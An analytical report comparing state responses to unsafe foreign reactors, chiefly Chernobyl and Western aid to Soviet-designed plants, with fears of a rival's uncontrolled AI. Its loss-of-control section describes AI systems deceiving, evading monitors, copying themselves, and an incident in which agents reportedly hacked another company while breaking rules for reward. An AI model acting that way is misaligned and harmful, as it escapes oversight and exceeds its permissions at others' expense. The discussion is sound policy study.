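# How states have responded to unsafe foreign reactors and laboratories, and what this suggests about fear of a rival's uncontrolled AI

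## What does it mean to fear another country's accident?

Governments usually worry about what a foreign technology's owner might do with it, but sometimes they worry that it might fail and cause harm across borders. After the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, Western governments paid to repair or close other Soviet-designed reactors. The United States made a threat over a reactor that Cuba was building, and governments have quarrelled over laboratories in the Soviet Union, China and Ukraine. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same worry, since one country might build a system that it cannot control and that harms everyone else.

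Accident risk is the chance that a technology will harm people through failure or error, without its owner intending it. Most theories of war deal with other reasons for fearing a foreign technology, but in practice states have several reasons at once.

### One plant, three fears

In a hypothetical case, a country builds a nuclear power station ten kilometres inside its border, and for most of the year the wind blows into the neighbouring country.

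The neighbour's officials might fear that the owner will use the plant against them, for instance by extracting plutonium from the spent fuel to make a bomb. They might also fear that the plant will make its owner stronger. With cheap electricity, nuclear engineers and a possible route to a weapon, the owner could drive a harder bargain over a disputed river without attacking anyone. Lastly, they might fear an accident, in which a tired crew switches off the wrong pump, the core overheats, and a radioactive cloud crosses the border although nobody in the owner's government wanted it to.

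Each fear has a different remedy. Inspectors who count the fuel help ease the fear of a bomb. A neighbour that fears the owner's growing strength can seek allies or start its own power programme. New pumps and a better-trained crew help ease the fear of an accident, but they may increase the fear of the owner's strength, because a plant that runs well for forty years makes its owner richer. Closing the plant addresses all three fears, so it is hard to tell why a neighbour demands it. The neighbour could have any or all of these fears, or could simply want to sell electricity to the owner.

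### From a request to a strike

The neighbour has a range of possible responses. In rough order of severity, it can:

1. ask for notice, meaning a promise that the owner will call at once if something goes wrong;
2. ask for inspection, so that outside engineers can see the plant for themselves;
3. give aid, such as equipment, money or training;
4. give conditional aid, which is help in return for a promise, such as closing the reactor by a set date;
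5. apply pressure, which covers measures short of force: protests, import bans, funding cuts, lawsuits, threats to block the owner's membership of an organisation;
6. commit sabotage, which means covert damage, including by cyber means;
7. carry out a strike, a military attack on the facility.

The first four need the owner's agreement, pressure is meant to obtain it, and sabotage and strikes don't require it. The order is rough. A ban on the plant's electricity could hurt the owner far more than a small act of sabotage, and a thorough inspection could expose secrets that the owner values more than any amount of aid.

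Preventive action is force or sabotage used now against a danger expected later. Pre-emptive action is a response to an attack that a state believes is imminent. Writers often swap the two words. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), although an attack at that point would mostly be preventive. Accident risk can prompt preventive action, but the idea of pre-emption fits it badly because a reactor about to melt down is an imminent danger but not an attack.

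### Why the standard theory is about power

Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why states start wars over future dangers. In *Preventive War*, Jack Levy defines such a war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. On this "better now than later" logic, a declining state fights because it expects worse odds, or harsher demands, if it waits. Levy treats the specific quarrel as secondary to the issue of power. His examples include the Israeli strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Israel attacked these nuclear sites because it feared they would be used to develop weapons, not because it thought they were unsafe.

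War harms both sides, so why don't they make a deal instead? James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard answer. The rising state would promise to keep its demands modest, because it too would rather avoid a war, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had grown strong. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it never expects the rival to attack. He applies this to 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would be able to do in the Balkans. Russia could have offered to hold back there, but the offer would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making.

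Fearon's model makes the point exact. Two states divide something they both want, period after period. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or fights. Let $p_1$ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and $p_2$ its higher chance later. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both states put on the next period relative to this one, and let $c_B$ be what a war costs the declining state. Preventive attack is then rational for the declining state when

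$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2.$$

Suppose the rising state would win a war with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 later, and $\delta$ is 0.9. Holding the whole prize for one period is worth 1, so holding it forever is worth 10. War does damage worth 1 to the declining state. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it accepts peace, the best the rising state can offer is the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. From then on the rising state will demand 0.8 of the prize, which is 0.7 for its chance of winning plus 0.1 because its rival would rather avoid the damage of war. The remaining 0.2 per period is worth 1.8 today. Peace is therefore worth 2.8 to the declining state, less than the 5 it expects from war, so it fights.

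Suppose the plant upwind adds a chance of disaster but does not change military strength. Then $p_2$ equals $p_1$ and the left side of the inequality is negative. The condition fails however small the losses from war, so the neighbour in the model has no reason to attack.

If the expected harm from an accident were large enough, a government might still decide that a strike was worth its consequences. But the bargaining would be quite different from the bargaining with Fearon's rising state. The owner of an unsafe plant also loses from an accident, usually more than anyone else, and it can make the plant safer without weakening itself. Fearon's rising state has few ways to head off an attack, and one of them is to give up or limit the sources of its new strength. The plant's owner may still break a safety promise made in return for aid. Once it has spent the money, it will be tempted to keep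 the reactor running past the agreed date if it still needs the electricity.

Pre-emptive war also involves a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who cannot trust each other not to shoot first. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism drives both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. Neither account applies to accidents, because no state gains an advantage by having one first.

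Some scholars define prevention more broadly than Levy does. He notes that Jonathan Renshon counts any action to forestall "a grave national security threat" and that Paul Schroeder includes force meant to rescue a threatened international order, but he objects that such wide definitions make it harder to tell causes apart. Bombing an unsafe reactor could count as prevention under Renshon's definition, but would count under Levy's only if the motive were power. Here, "preventive action" has the wider meaning, so that it covers attacks on unsafe plants, while "preventive-war theory" refers to Levy's and Fearon's narrower subject.

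### When nobody can stop the system

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Published definitions differ mainly in how severe the situation must be. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people may also give up control passively, without any resistance from the system.

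A foreign government would find some of these situations much easier to notice than others. A reactor explosion is easy to notice, at least for anyone with a radiation detector. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control in levels and predicts that it will emerge gradually as AI systems gain influence over decisions. If this is right, there may be no single day on which a neighbour could say that the accident had happened.

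Bengio and colleagues think a serious loss of control would require three conditions at once. The system would need abilities such as long-range planning, deception, evading its monitors and copying itself to new machines, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and enough access and permissions for them to matter. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. By October the evidence had shifted somewhat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, cites investigations of an incident that summer, in which agents built by the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, as evidence that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. That incident still fell far short of a system that nobody can stop.

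Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China: a rival overtakes you, the race sets off a war, or people lose control of the technology itself. The first is the old fear of a stronger neighbour. The third is accident risk, where a rival's failure could matter as much as its success. A rival that succeeds may gain a lasting advantage over everyone, but Rendall and colleagues think that a single failure to align a system, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intended, could be catastrophic for all. They reason that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself through the internet and take resources that people need, even without any hostility towards them. Unlike radioactive fallout, these copies would not thin out with distance or decay over time, so no country would be far enough away to be safe.

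People still disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's existence or that it poses none.

The word "accident" also describes uncontrolled AI less well than a reactor failure. A reactor core has no aims, whereas a misaligned AI system would pursue a goal that no government had chosen. The harm might look like an attack to the country that suffered it, even though the system's owner was just as much a victim.

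Much of the writing on AI and war leaves aside the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for example, is about wars that adversaries might start because they expect AI to let the United States dominate them, an instance of Fearon's commitment problem. The best-known proposal that could cover both fears is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from 2025. Its claim is that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens their survival, and that the prospect of sabotage deters such projects.

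AI also brings a response that is not among the seven listed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer believes its rival's safety measures are worse than its own and so hurries to finish first. "Preemption" here means winning a race, not attacking the rival. The paper argues that each developer reasons this way about the others, and that the hurry raises the danger for all of them. This response would make no sense for reactors, because nobody becomes safer by completing an identical plant before the neighbour does.

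### What a handful of cases can show

Comparing historical cases is an ordinary way to study events that nobody can run as an experiment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls it a critical tool for policy on harms that have not happened yet, but adds that its own comparisons with oil and tobacco companies do not mean AI will follow the same path. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a concern among researchers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They have only one such history to learn from, which they call the n=1 problem, and its surviving records may be biased.

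Disputes over foreign accident risk are only slightly more numerous. If one such dispute in ten ended in a strike, and the disputes were independent, five in a row would still pass without a strike 59 per cent of the time. If the true rate were one in five, this would happen about a third of the time. A short record of restraint can therefore rule out that strikes are the normal outcome, but it cannot show that they are very rare. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke builds on Fearon to argue that wars arise from uncertainty that the states themselves could not resolve, so explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. That may be too pessimistic about disputes in which nobody seriously considered force, but it is a good reason to distrust neat explanations of the close calls.

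Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motivation that may be present in a war, rather than classify wars as preventive or not, because most wars have several causes. Accident risk was likewise one motive among several in most of these disputes, so the important question is how much of a government's conduct it explains.

Restraint is the hardest response to interpret. A government that worried about a foreign laboratory and did nothing leaves little for a historian to find, and it is easy to read too much into the restraint that historians do find. When Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, Britain did not fight. Levy reports Scott Silverstone's explanation that British leaders feared an attack would leave behind an unstable and illegitimate order. In his own work with Norrin Ripsman, Levy instead stresses that the British expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Britain's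 decision not to fight is consistent with both explanations.

The trouble is worse when the owner has nuclear weapons. Levy points out that the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from getting the bomb, although both programmes threatened the kind of power shift his theory describes. Since it held back even then, the absence of a strike on an unsafe Soviet reactor or Chinese laboratory is little evidence of how it views accident risk in particular. Disputes in which the owner was weak enough to attack are better evidence.

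## What made Soviet-designed reactors a danger abroad, and what did other governments do?

Soviet-designed reactors are the largest and best-documented case of accident risk from abroad. In 1986 most of them belonged to the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower and the chief rival of the Western governments whose people the reactors endangered. By 1992 it had broken up, and many of the reactors belonged to poorer states that wanted Western money.

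### How an RBMK could run away

The reactor that exploded at the Chernobyl power station on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water to carry off heat. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety in Ukraine and Russia* (1996), the fuel sits in about 1,700 vertical tubes running through a large graphite core. Water flows up the tubes and boils, and the steam drives a turbine.

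Four months after the explosion, Soviet experts told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, that the operators had caused it by breaking several rules. The agency's safety advisers largely accepted this at the time. After two Soviet commissions produced new evidence, the advisers put much more weight on the reactor's design in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

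The RBMK's basic weakness was its response to steam. Uranium splits more readily when it meets slow neutrons, and in an RBMK the graphite does most of the slowing, while the cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons. When steam replaces part of the water, the coolant absorbs fewer neutrons and the chain reaction speeds up, according to the European Nuclear Society. The extra heat then boils more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles "voids" and this behavior a positive void coefficient. In most Western power reactors the water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so losing water weakens the chain reaction.

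Reactivity, written $\rho$, measures how far a chain reaction is from balance. If each generation of neutrons is $k$ times as large as the one before, then

$$\rho = \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

When a uranium nucleus splits, most of the neutrons come out almost immediately, but a small fraction, $\beta$, comes out seconds later. While the reactivity $\rho$ is below $\beta$, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so people and machines have time to respond. Once $\rho$ exceeds $\beta$, the immediate neutrons alone can make it grow, and power can multiply several times within a second or so.

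The effect of losing cooling water in an RBMK depended on the age of its fuel. With a fresh load, losing all the water would have lowered reactivity by about $2\beta$. Once the reactor had settled into regular refuelling, the same loss would have raised reactivity by 4 to 5$\beta$, far more than a runaway needs. According to the design documents, reactivity would fall in both conditions. The actual effect changed partly because the first load included extra neutron absorbers, which the designers let operators remove as the fuel burnt. One of the Soviet commissions attributed the large increase to a wish to get more energy out of the fuel. In August 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that some analysts suspected Soviet authorities of sacrificing some safety to hold down running costs.

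At normal power, other effects outweighed this one, so a rise in power still tended to correct itself. That protection failed at low power. On the night of the accident, the crew of Unit 4 lowered the reactor's power to test whether a turbine that was spinning down could keep cooling pumps running during a power cut. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the power dropped to 30 and the crew could raise it only to 200. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, had built up during hours of running at half power, so the crew compensated by raising almost all the control rods out of the core.

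Plant rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to stay in the core. Later calculations put the real figure at 6 to 8. The crew probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to work through its measurements. They also thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread, and did not realise that removing rods made the void coefficient larger. By then the top and bottom halves of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors, but the operators could not see which was running hotter. The in-core systems were switched off at low power, so they relied on detectors outside the core, all at its mid-height.

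The control rods were also flawed. Most had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water, which had been absorbing neutrons at the bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by adding reactivity, an effect engineers call positive scram. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

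At 01:23:04 the crew cut off the steam to the turbine. The four pumps it powered began to slow, so less water reached the fuel and more of it boiled. The emergency shutdown signal came at 01:23:40, and three seconds later alarms went off for excessive power. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst tubes. If more burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne plate above the core, and the rising plate would tear open the remaining tubes. An RBMK also has no full containment, the strong steel-and-concrete building that encloses most Western reactors. The Los Angeles Times reported that IAEA analysts thought such a building would have greatly reduced the release.

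Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The IAEA's advisers thought positive scram was probably a decisive factor. But three Soviet computer models gave peaks of roughly 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting power, and none reproduced the speed of the real runaway. The advisers argued that the exact trigger hardly mattered, since a failed pump or a single burst tube could have set off much the same accident.

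The designers knew about the problem with the rods. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered positive scram in 1983, and the chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes that he never made. The Soviet delegation left positive scram out of its 1986 account to the IAEA and acknowledged it only in 1987, after Western analysts had worked out that something like it must have happened. For at least a year, a foreign government that trusted the Soviet explanation would have worried about crew training and missed a fault in the shutdown system.

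The Soviet Union did fix the fault. It replaced the rods with a type that left no water column beneath them, put 80 to 90 extra absorbers into each core, and began to switch to fuel with more of the uranium isotope that splits easily. The IAEA gives these figures for the main changes:

| | April 1986 | After the Soviet changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added by losing all cooling water | 4 to 5$\beta$ | about 1$\beta$ |
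| Time for control rods to go fully in | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Equivalent rods kept in the core | minimum of 15 | 43 to 48 |
| Separate fast shutdown system | none | 24 rods that remove over 2$\beta$ in under 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | no limit | 700 megawatts of heat |

The information in the right-hand column comes from Soviet specialists, and the IAEA's advisory group, INSAG, repeated much of it with the phrase "INSAG has been told". A paper by Kubarev (1993) also describes 80 fixed absorbers and modified rods, and presents measurements from reactors that had them. If the figures are right, the reactors' shutdown systems could now remove reactivity faster than a loss of water would add it, and a repeat of the 1986 runaway had become much less likely before Western governments had paid for much. Other weaknesses remained. The six oldest RBMKs lacked the reinforced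 compartments that later units used to contain a leak.

Western experts also worried about the VVER-440/230, the oldest Soviet pressurised-water model, whose core is cooled by water kept under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. Van Oudenaren notes in *The Limits of Conditionality* (2001) that it resembled Western reactors and had no inherent flaw like the RBMK's. But it lacked a strong containment and proper emergency cooling, and the steel vessel around the core was growing brittle with age.

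### Two days before anyone abroad knew

The Soviet government at first said nothing in public about the explosion. Two days later, on the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive contamination on a worker's shoes. The staff looked for a leak in their own plant and found none. Other Swedish stations had similar readings, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east, so Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet television broadcast a brief statement that evening.

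Fuel and fission products escaped from Chernobyl for about ten days. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited American government programmes for Congress, described the damage in *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991). Soviet authorities estimated the release at about 50 million curies, compared with about 15 curies from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident contaminated over 100,000 square kilometres. The Soviet authorities resettled more than 116,000 people and had spent about $5.6 billion by the end of 1989.

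Winds and rain spread Chernobyl's fallout over Eastern Europe and Scandinavia, and, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000), instruments detected it in the United States. Farmers lost crops, and West Germany paid its farmers more than $100 million in compensation, Austria nearly $70 million, and Hungary and the United Kingdom about $10 million each. These governments used their own money, and none made a formal claim against the Soviet Union. The payments total about $190 million, which leaves out most of the harm abroad but is so far below the Soviet Union's own losses that it almost certainly lost more than any of its neighbours.

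### 1986 to 1990: notice, visits and no money

While the Soviet Union remained a rival, it modified its reactors on its own, and the outside response was mostly meetings and agreements. On 9 May 1986 the IAEA's Director General went to Moscow, where Soviet officials agreed to share information about the Chernobyl accident. On 21 May the agency's board called a meeting of experts, held in Vienna from 25 to 29 August.

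The agency's members then adopted two conventions. Under the first, a state would warn others of a nuclear accident that might affect them, and the second covered emergency assistance. By late 1991 more than 70 of the 112 member states had joined them. The conventions were the mildest of the seven responses to an unsafe plant, but they were still worth having after the two days of Soviet silence in April 1986.

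International inspection was limited. The IAEA sent teams to review how plants were run, but only when the host country asked, and the host chose which reactor they saw. GAO found that by September 1991 the teams had visited only 13 of the 61 Soviet-designed reactors then operating, and the agency rarely checked whether anyone had acted on its advice. About $10 million of the agency's $168 million budget went to safety and radiation protection. In 1989 the companies that ran reactors formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which exchanged staff and information between plants and soon covered 29 nations.

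In the years right after Chernobyl, some states wanted to make the IAEA's safety standards compulsory. The United States feared Soviet reactors but did not want inspectors with authority over its own. It opposed compulsory standards, arguing that they would infringe national sovereignty and that each country was responsible for its own reactors. GAO recommended that the State Department reconsider. A Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, and all the countries that operated Soviet-built reactors joined it.

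Western nuclear companies also had a reason to emphasize the crew's mistakes over the reactor's design, because they had to convince an anxious public that no such accident could happen at home. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, their spokesmen endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error while stressing how much the RBMK differed from Western reactors.

### The inspectors get in

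According to Van Oudenaren, the West first had a chance to play a direct part in reactor safety when communism collapsed. Visiting teams could then see plants and documents that had been secret, and they were alarmed by what they found. In November 1990 and June 1991, IAEA missions visited Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant, which had four VVER-440/230 reactors. They reported poor working practices, weak radiation protection, incomplete operating procedures and little structured training. The second mission advised the Bulgarian government that it was imprudent to keep running the reactors in that state.

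When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, probably 15 RBMKs were operating, with 11 in Russia, 2 in Ukraine and 2 in Lithuania. Van Oudenaren counts 16, but that figure seems to include Chernobyl's Unit 2, which a fire had disabled earlier that year. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994) also gives 15. Ten VVER-440/230s were also running, four in Russia, four at Kozloduy and two at Bohunice in what is now Slovakia. Six others had already shut down, two in Armenia and four at Greifswald in the former East Germany.

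These plants would be hard to replace because RBMKs produced almost half of Soviet nuclear electricity in 1990. The U.S. Department of Energy pointed out that whole towns had grown up around the stations and depended on them for work. People would therefore lose far more than electricity if a station closed.

The collapse also made some plants more dangerous. Conditions at Kozloduy worsened in spring 1991, after Russian technicians left in a dispute over wages. In Ukraine and Russia, stations could not pay their staff regularly or buy spare parts, because many customers did not pay for their electricity. Chernobyl ran so short of fuel that its managers moved partly used fuel from the disabled Unit 2 into the other reactors. Western aid therefore grew when outsiders had better access, more knowledge, and new reasons for fear. We cannot separate these causes by timing alone, but the RBMK's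 worst physical defects had already become less severe by then, which suggests that access mattered a good deal.

### Munich and the quarrel over a joint fund

At their Munich summit in July 1992, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial countries, agreed on a common programme. Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, had asked for $700 million to repair ageing pipes and tighten management at the most dangerous plants. He wanted a single fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a new bank set up to finance the former communist economies.

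As the summit opened, The Independent's *The G7 Summit* (1992) reported that the Europeans favoured a large joint effort, whereas the United States, Canada and Japan wanted to deal directly with each country they helped. British and French officials already expected Kohl's fund to fail. Independent estimates of the cost of a safe nuclear industry in the region ranged from $2.5 billion to $130 billion.

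Much of the quarrel was about contracts. European delegates said that the other governments expected their own firms to win more work outside a central programme. Savill (1992), in *G7 Meeting in Munich*, reported that the Americans wanted the profitable part of the aid to benefit companies such as Westinghouse, while the French hoped that it would go to their own reactor builder, Framatome. One European official called the dispute "a thinly veiled agenda of commercial competition and greed", but said the Germans were "really genuinely scared" because they lived close to Ukraine. These unnamed Europeans were not neutral witnesses to American motives, but they admitted that France had the same motive, which makes the general charge fairly credible. Governments could still have been afraid of the reactors while wanting their own companies to profit from the repairs.

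The Americans largely got the arrangement they wanted, in which most aid would go directly from donor to recipient and a smaller joint fund would cover whatever direct aid left out. An official told Savill that the fund was needed for places "where no one wants to go", such as Kozloduy. It opened at the EBRD in February 1993 as the Nuclear Safety Account. By mid-1994, 13 countries and the European Union (EU) had pledged about $157 million to it, including $15 million from the United States. The pledges to the fund made up about a fifth of the $785 million in aid that donors had promised or planned by then.

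*Nuclear safety cooperation for Soviet designed reactors*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, lists the five parts of the Munich programme. Donors would help plants to operate more safely, pay for quick technical repairs, strengthen the national regulators, study ways to replace the less safe plants with other energy sources or energy savings, and upgrade the newer ones. To avoid paying for the same work twice, they set up a coordination centre in Brussels with a database of projects. Several officials complained to GAO that the database was incomplete.

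Western governments could attach conditions to the money they offered, but they treated closing a reactor as the owner's decision, and the programme did not order any closures. In April 1993 the British Prime Minister told Parliament that Britain had paid £8.25 million into the Nuclear Safety Account and that the long-term future of the plants was a matter for the governments that owned them (Hansard, 1993).

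### Patch and close, or upgrade

According to Van Oudenaren, the donors divided Soviet-designed reactors into two classes. They judged that no reasonable sum would bring an RBMK or a VVER-440/230 up to Western standards, so those reactors would get cheap, quick repairs and then close as soon as practical. The newer VVER-440/213 and VVER-1000 had more safety features, and the VVER-1000 had a containment much like a Western one, so these reactors would get more expensive improvements and keep running.

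The plan offered the owners Western help to finish or improve newer reactors, which would reduce their need for the old ones. The Munich programme included no explicit conditions, but conditional aid became central to Western policy soon afterwards. Bulgaria accepted the first such agreement in June 1993. The Nuclear Safety Account gave it 24 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for repairs at Kozloduy, and Bulgaria promised to close the two oldest reactors by the end of 1997 and the next two a year later.

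The donors offered help with newer reactors in return for closing the old ones, but they had trouble maintaining this bargain. Western opponents of nuclear power did not want to help finish or improve any reactor, and refusing that help would have removed the reward for closing the old ones. Some Eastern officials were happy to take the money for new reactors and keep the old ones too. Repairs to an old reactor could also weaken the case for closing it, because new fire doors and a better control room made the plant safer and gave the operator a new investment to recover.

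The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American reactor regulator, estimated that replacing the least safe plants would take 8 to 10 years and cost about $20 billion. Western governments would give grants for urgent repairs but not for whole power stations, so larger projects depended on loans. In June 1993 the EU opened a credit line of 1.1 billion ECU through Euratom, its atomic energy body, and the EBRD also offered to lend. Lenders wanted evidence that they would be repaid, which was hard to provide in countries where nobody could predict how much electricity people would need or what they would pay for it.

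### What the money bought

The EU was the largest donor, working through two general aid programmes, PHARE for central and eastern Europe and TACIS for the former Soviet republics. In Bulgaria, PHARE committed 11.5 million ECU in 1991. The money paid for a partnership between the Kozloduy nuclear plant and a plant run by the French electricity company, and for a group of West European regulators to help Bulgaria build an inspectorate that could license reactors.

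TACIS paid for studies of the RBMK. The European Commission's *Expert Review of RBMK Consortium Report* describes a safety review by eight Western countries and the three states that ran such reactors, Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania. They examined core physics, control systems, human error, engineering quality and the role of regulators, and by March 1994 had made more than 300 recommendations. Operators and designers had already recognised and acted on many of these, but others were new and important. The review was based on two of the newest units, Smolensk 3 and Ignalina 2, so it is a weaker guide to the oldest RBMKs, which had the least protection against a leak.

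The American programme grew out of the Lisbon Initiative, which the United States announced at a conference on aid to the former Soviet republics in May 1992, a few weeks before the Munich summit. The Department of Energy paid for equipment and training, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised the new regulators. In 1994 the two agencies planned to spend about $150 million, including $85 million for Russia and $50 million for Ukraine.

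Fire was an obvious risk to address first. More than 100 fires had broken out in Soviet nuclear plants between 1980 and 1988, and one at Chernobyl in 1991 destroyed a turbine hall and disabled Unit 2's safety systems. The United States paid for smoke alarms, extinguishers, hoses and fire doors, as well as emergency instructions, backup power supplies and training centres. In Ukraine it bought a full-scale simulator for the Khmelnytskyy plant, so that crews could practise for accidents, and a smaller one for the regulators. Simulators and clearer instructions would have addressed some of what went wrong at Chernobyl in 1986, when the control room crew improvised changes to a test without understanding the state of the reactor.

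The aid started slowly. By May 1994 donors had completed projects worth $57 million, only about 7 per cent of the total by value. Western contractors refused to start some work without protection from lawsuits over any later accident. The United States had spent about $18 million by March of that year, but only $3.3 million of it had gone on equipment and products that had arrived. Much of the rest paid for headquarters staff, contractors' wages and travel, and support from American laboratories. Some of that was the unavoidable cost of training and advice, but a large part of the early money therefore stayed with organisations in the donor country.

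By November 1999, according to GAO, the United States and 20 other countries and international organisations had contributed about $1.9 billion to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. The American share was about $545 million, with $101 million for projects under the EBRD and $444 million for the work of the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Those two agencies had by then devoted 86 per cent of their spending to Russia and Ukraine. GAO criticised the Department of Energy for budgeting over $16 million for environmental centres, joint research and a laboratory near Chernobyl that did little or nothing directly to make any plant safer.

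Even the full $1.9 billion was less than a tenth of the $20 billion that the American regulator had thought it would cost to replace the riskiest plants. The donors could afford limited repairs, but governments that still needed the electricity would decide whether to close the plants.

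## Did aid and pressure make the reactors safer or close them?

By 2000, Western aid had made Soviet-designed reactors somewhat safer, though nobody could say by how much, and had done very little to close the oldest ones. Ten high-risk reactors closed between 1996 and 2009, all outside Russia. Eight were in countries that wanted to join the EU, and the prospect of membership seems to have done more to close those reactors than any grant.

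### How much safer?

In June 1999 nuclear safety experts from 32 countries and international organisations met in Vienna to assess a decade of work on the reactors. According to a 2000 GAO report, they concluded that the countries running the reactors had strengthened their regulators, improved how staff operated the plants, and set up programmes to correct design faults. But the regulators still needed more money and power to enforce their rules.

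Donor and recipient governments attended the meeting, and the American official who coordinated her country's nuclear safety aid chaired it, so almost everyone present had a reason to report success. American representatives were blunter about individual countries. They thought that only Hungary, the Czech Republic and, to some extent, Slovakia had made real progress in adopting Western safety practices, that Ukraine could not afford its own safety goals, and that Russia had made the least progress.

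That ranking is less encouraging than the overall verdict, because Hungary and the Czech Republic ran only newer models that the donors had always thought worth upgrading, while Russia had 15 of the 25 high-risk reactors still operating.

GAO had also looked for results in 1996, when it examined 13 of the 196 American projects. Eleven were late, and the only one finished was a study of Russia's energy options. Customs officials caused many of the delays. In one case they impounded 100 fire suits meant for the Smolensk plant because nobody had paid import duty, although the two governments had agreed that none was due. A court gave the suits to a local fire company, which couldn't use them and sent them on to the plant, about a year late. GAO thought it was too early to say whether the projects were improving safety, and recommended that the Department of Energy tie the programme's goals to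 performance measures.

By 2000 the department had such measures, but its examples mostly counted what it had delivered: training for more than 6,000 operators, seven simulators, and finished fire-safety work at five sites. American experts told GAO they believed the plants were safer but could not easily say by how much. The plants had only recently begun to record safety data in a standard way, so there were no earlier figures for comparison.

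Some owners used probabilistic risk assessments to put a number on safety. In these assessments, engineers estimate how often each possible failure would occur and how likely it is to lead to an accident. Lithuanian officials at the Vienna conference used such estimates to argue that one of their RBMKs had become much safer, but several American experts thought the presentation misleading. The results depend heavily on the data and on how thorough the engineers have been. The Department of Energy valued these assessments for their systematic search for weaknesses but did not think the final number alone could show that a plant was safer.

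Van Oudenaren suggests that the upgrades may be why there has been no second Chernobyl, though he admits that this is impossible to prove. The accident record can't show whether aid halved the danger. The RBMKs have together run for about 400 reactor-years since the end of 1991. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per year, they would have had only a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one, so the true risk was almost certainly lower. But that chance would have been 67 per cent at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 82 per cent at 1 in 2,000, so a clean record was likely either way. The Soviet Union had also fixed the worst fault in the control rods before most of the aid arrived.

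The evidence is better for some individual projects. Before 1998, operators at Ukraine's Khmelnytskyy plant had learnt only from books. The United States then gave the plant a full-scale simulator, and officials there told GAO that practice on it had helped the crew handle a real incident without shutting down, which avoided losing $600,000 in electricity sales. The training changed what the crew did, but the benefit the officials reported was financial rather than the prevention of an accident.

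### Promises made in return for money

Bulgaria's 1993 promise to close the four oldest reactors at Kozloduy by the end of 1998 was the first test of conditional aid. But closure depended on finding enough replacement electricity, and Kozloduy supplied 45.5 per cent of the country's power in 1994. The Bulgarian Socialist Party returned to power after elections in December 1994. By mid-1995 officials claimed that two of the reactors could run until 2004 and the other two until at least 2010.

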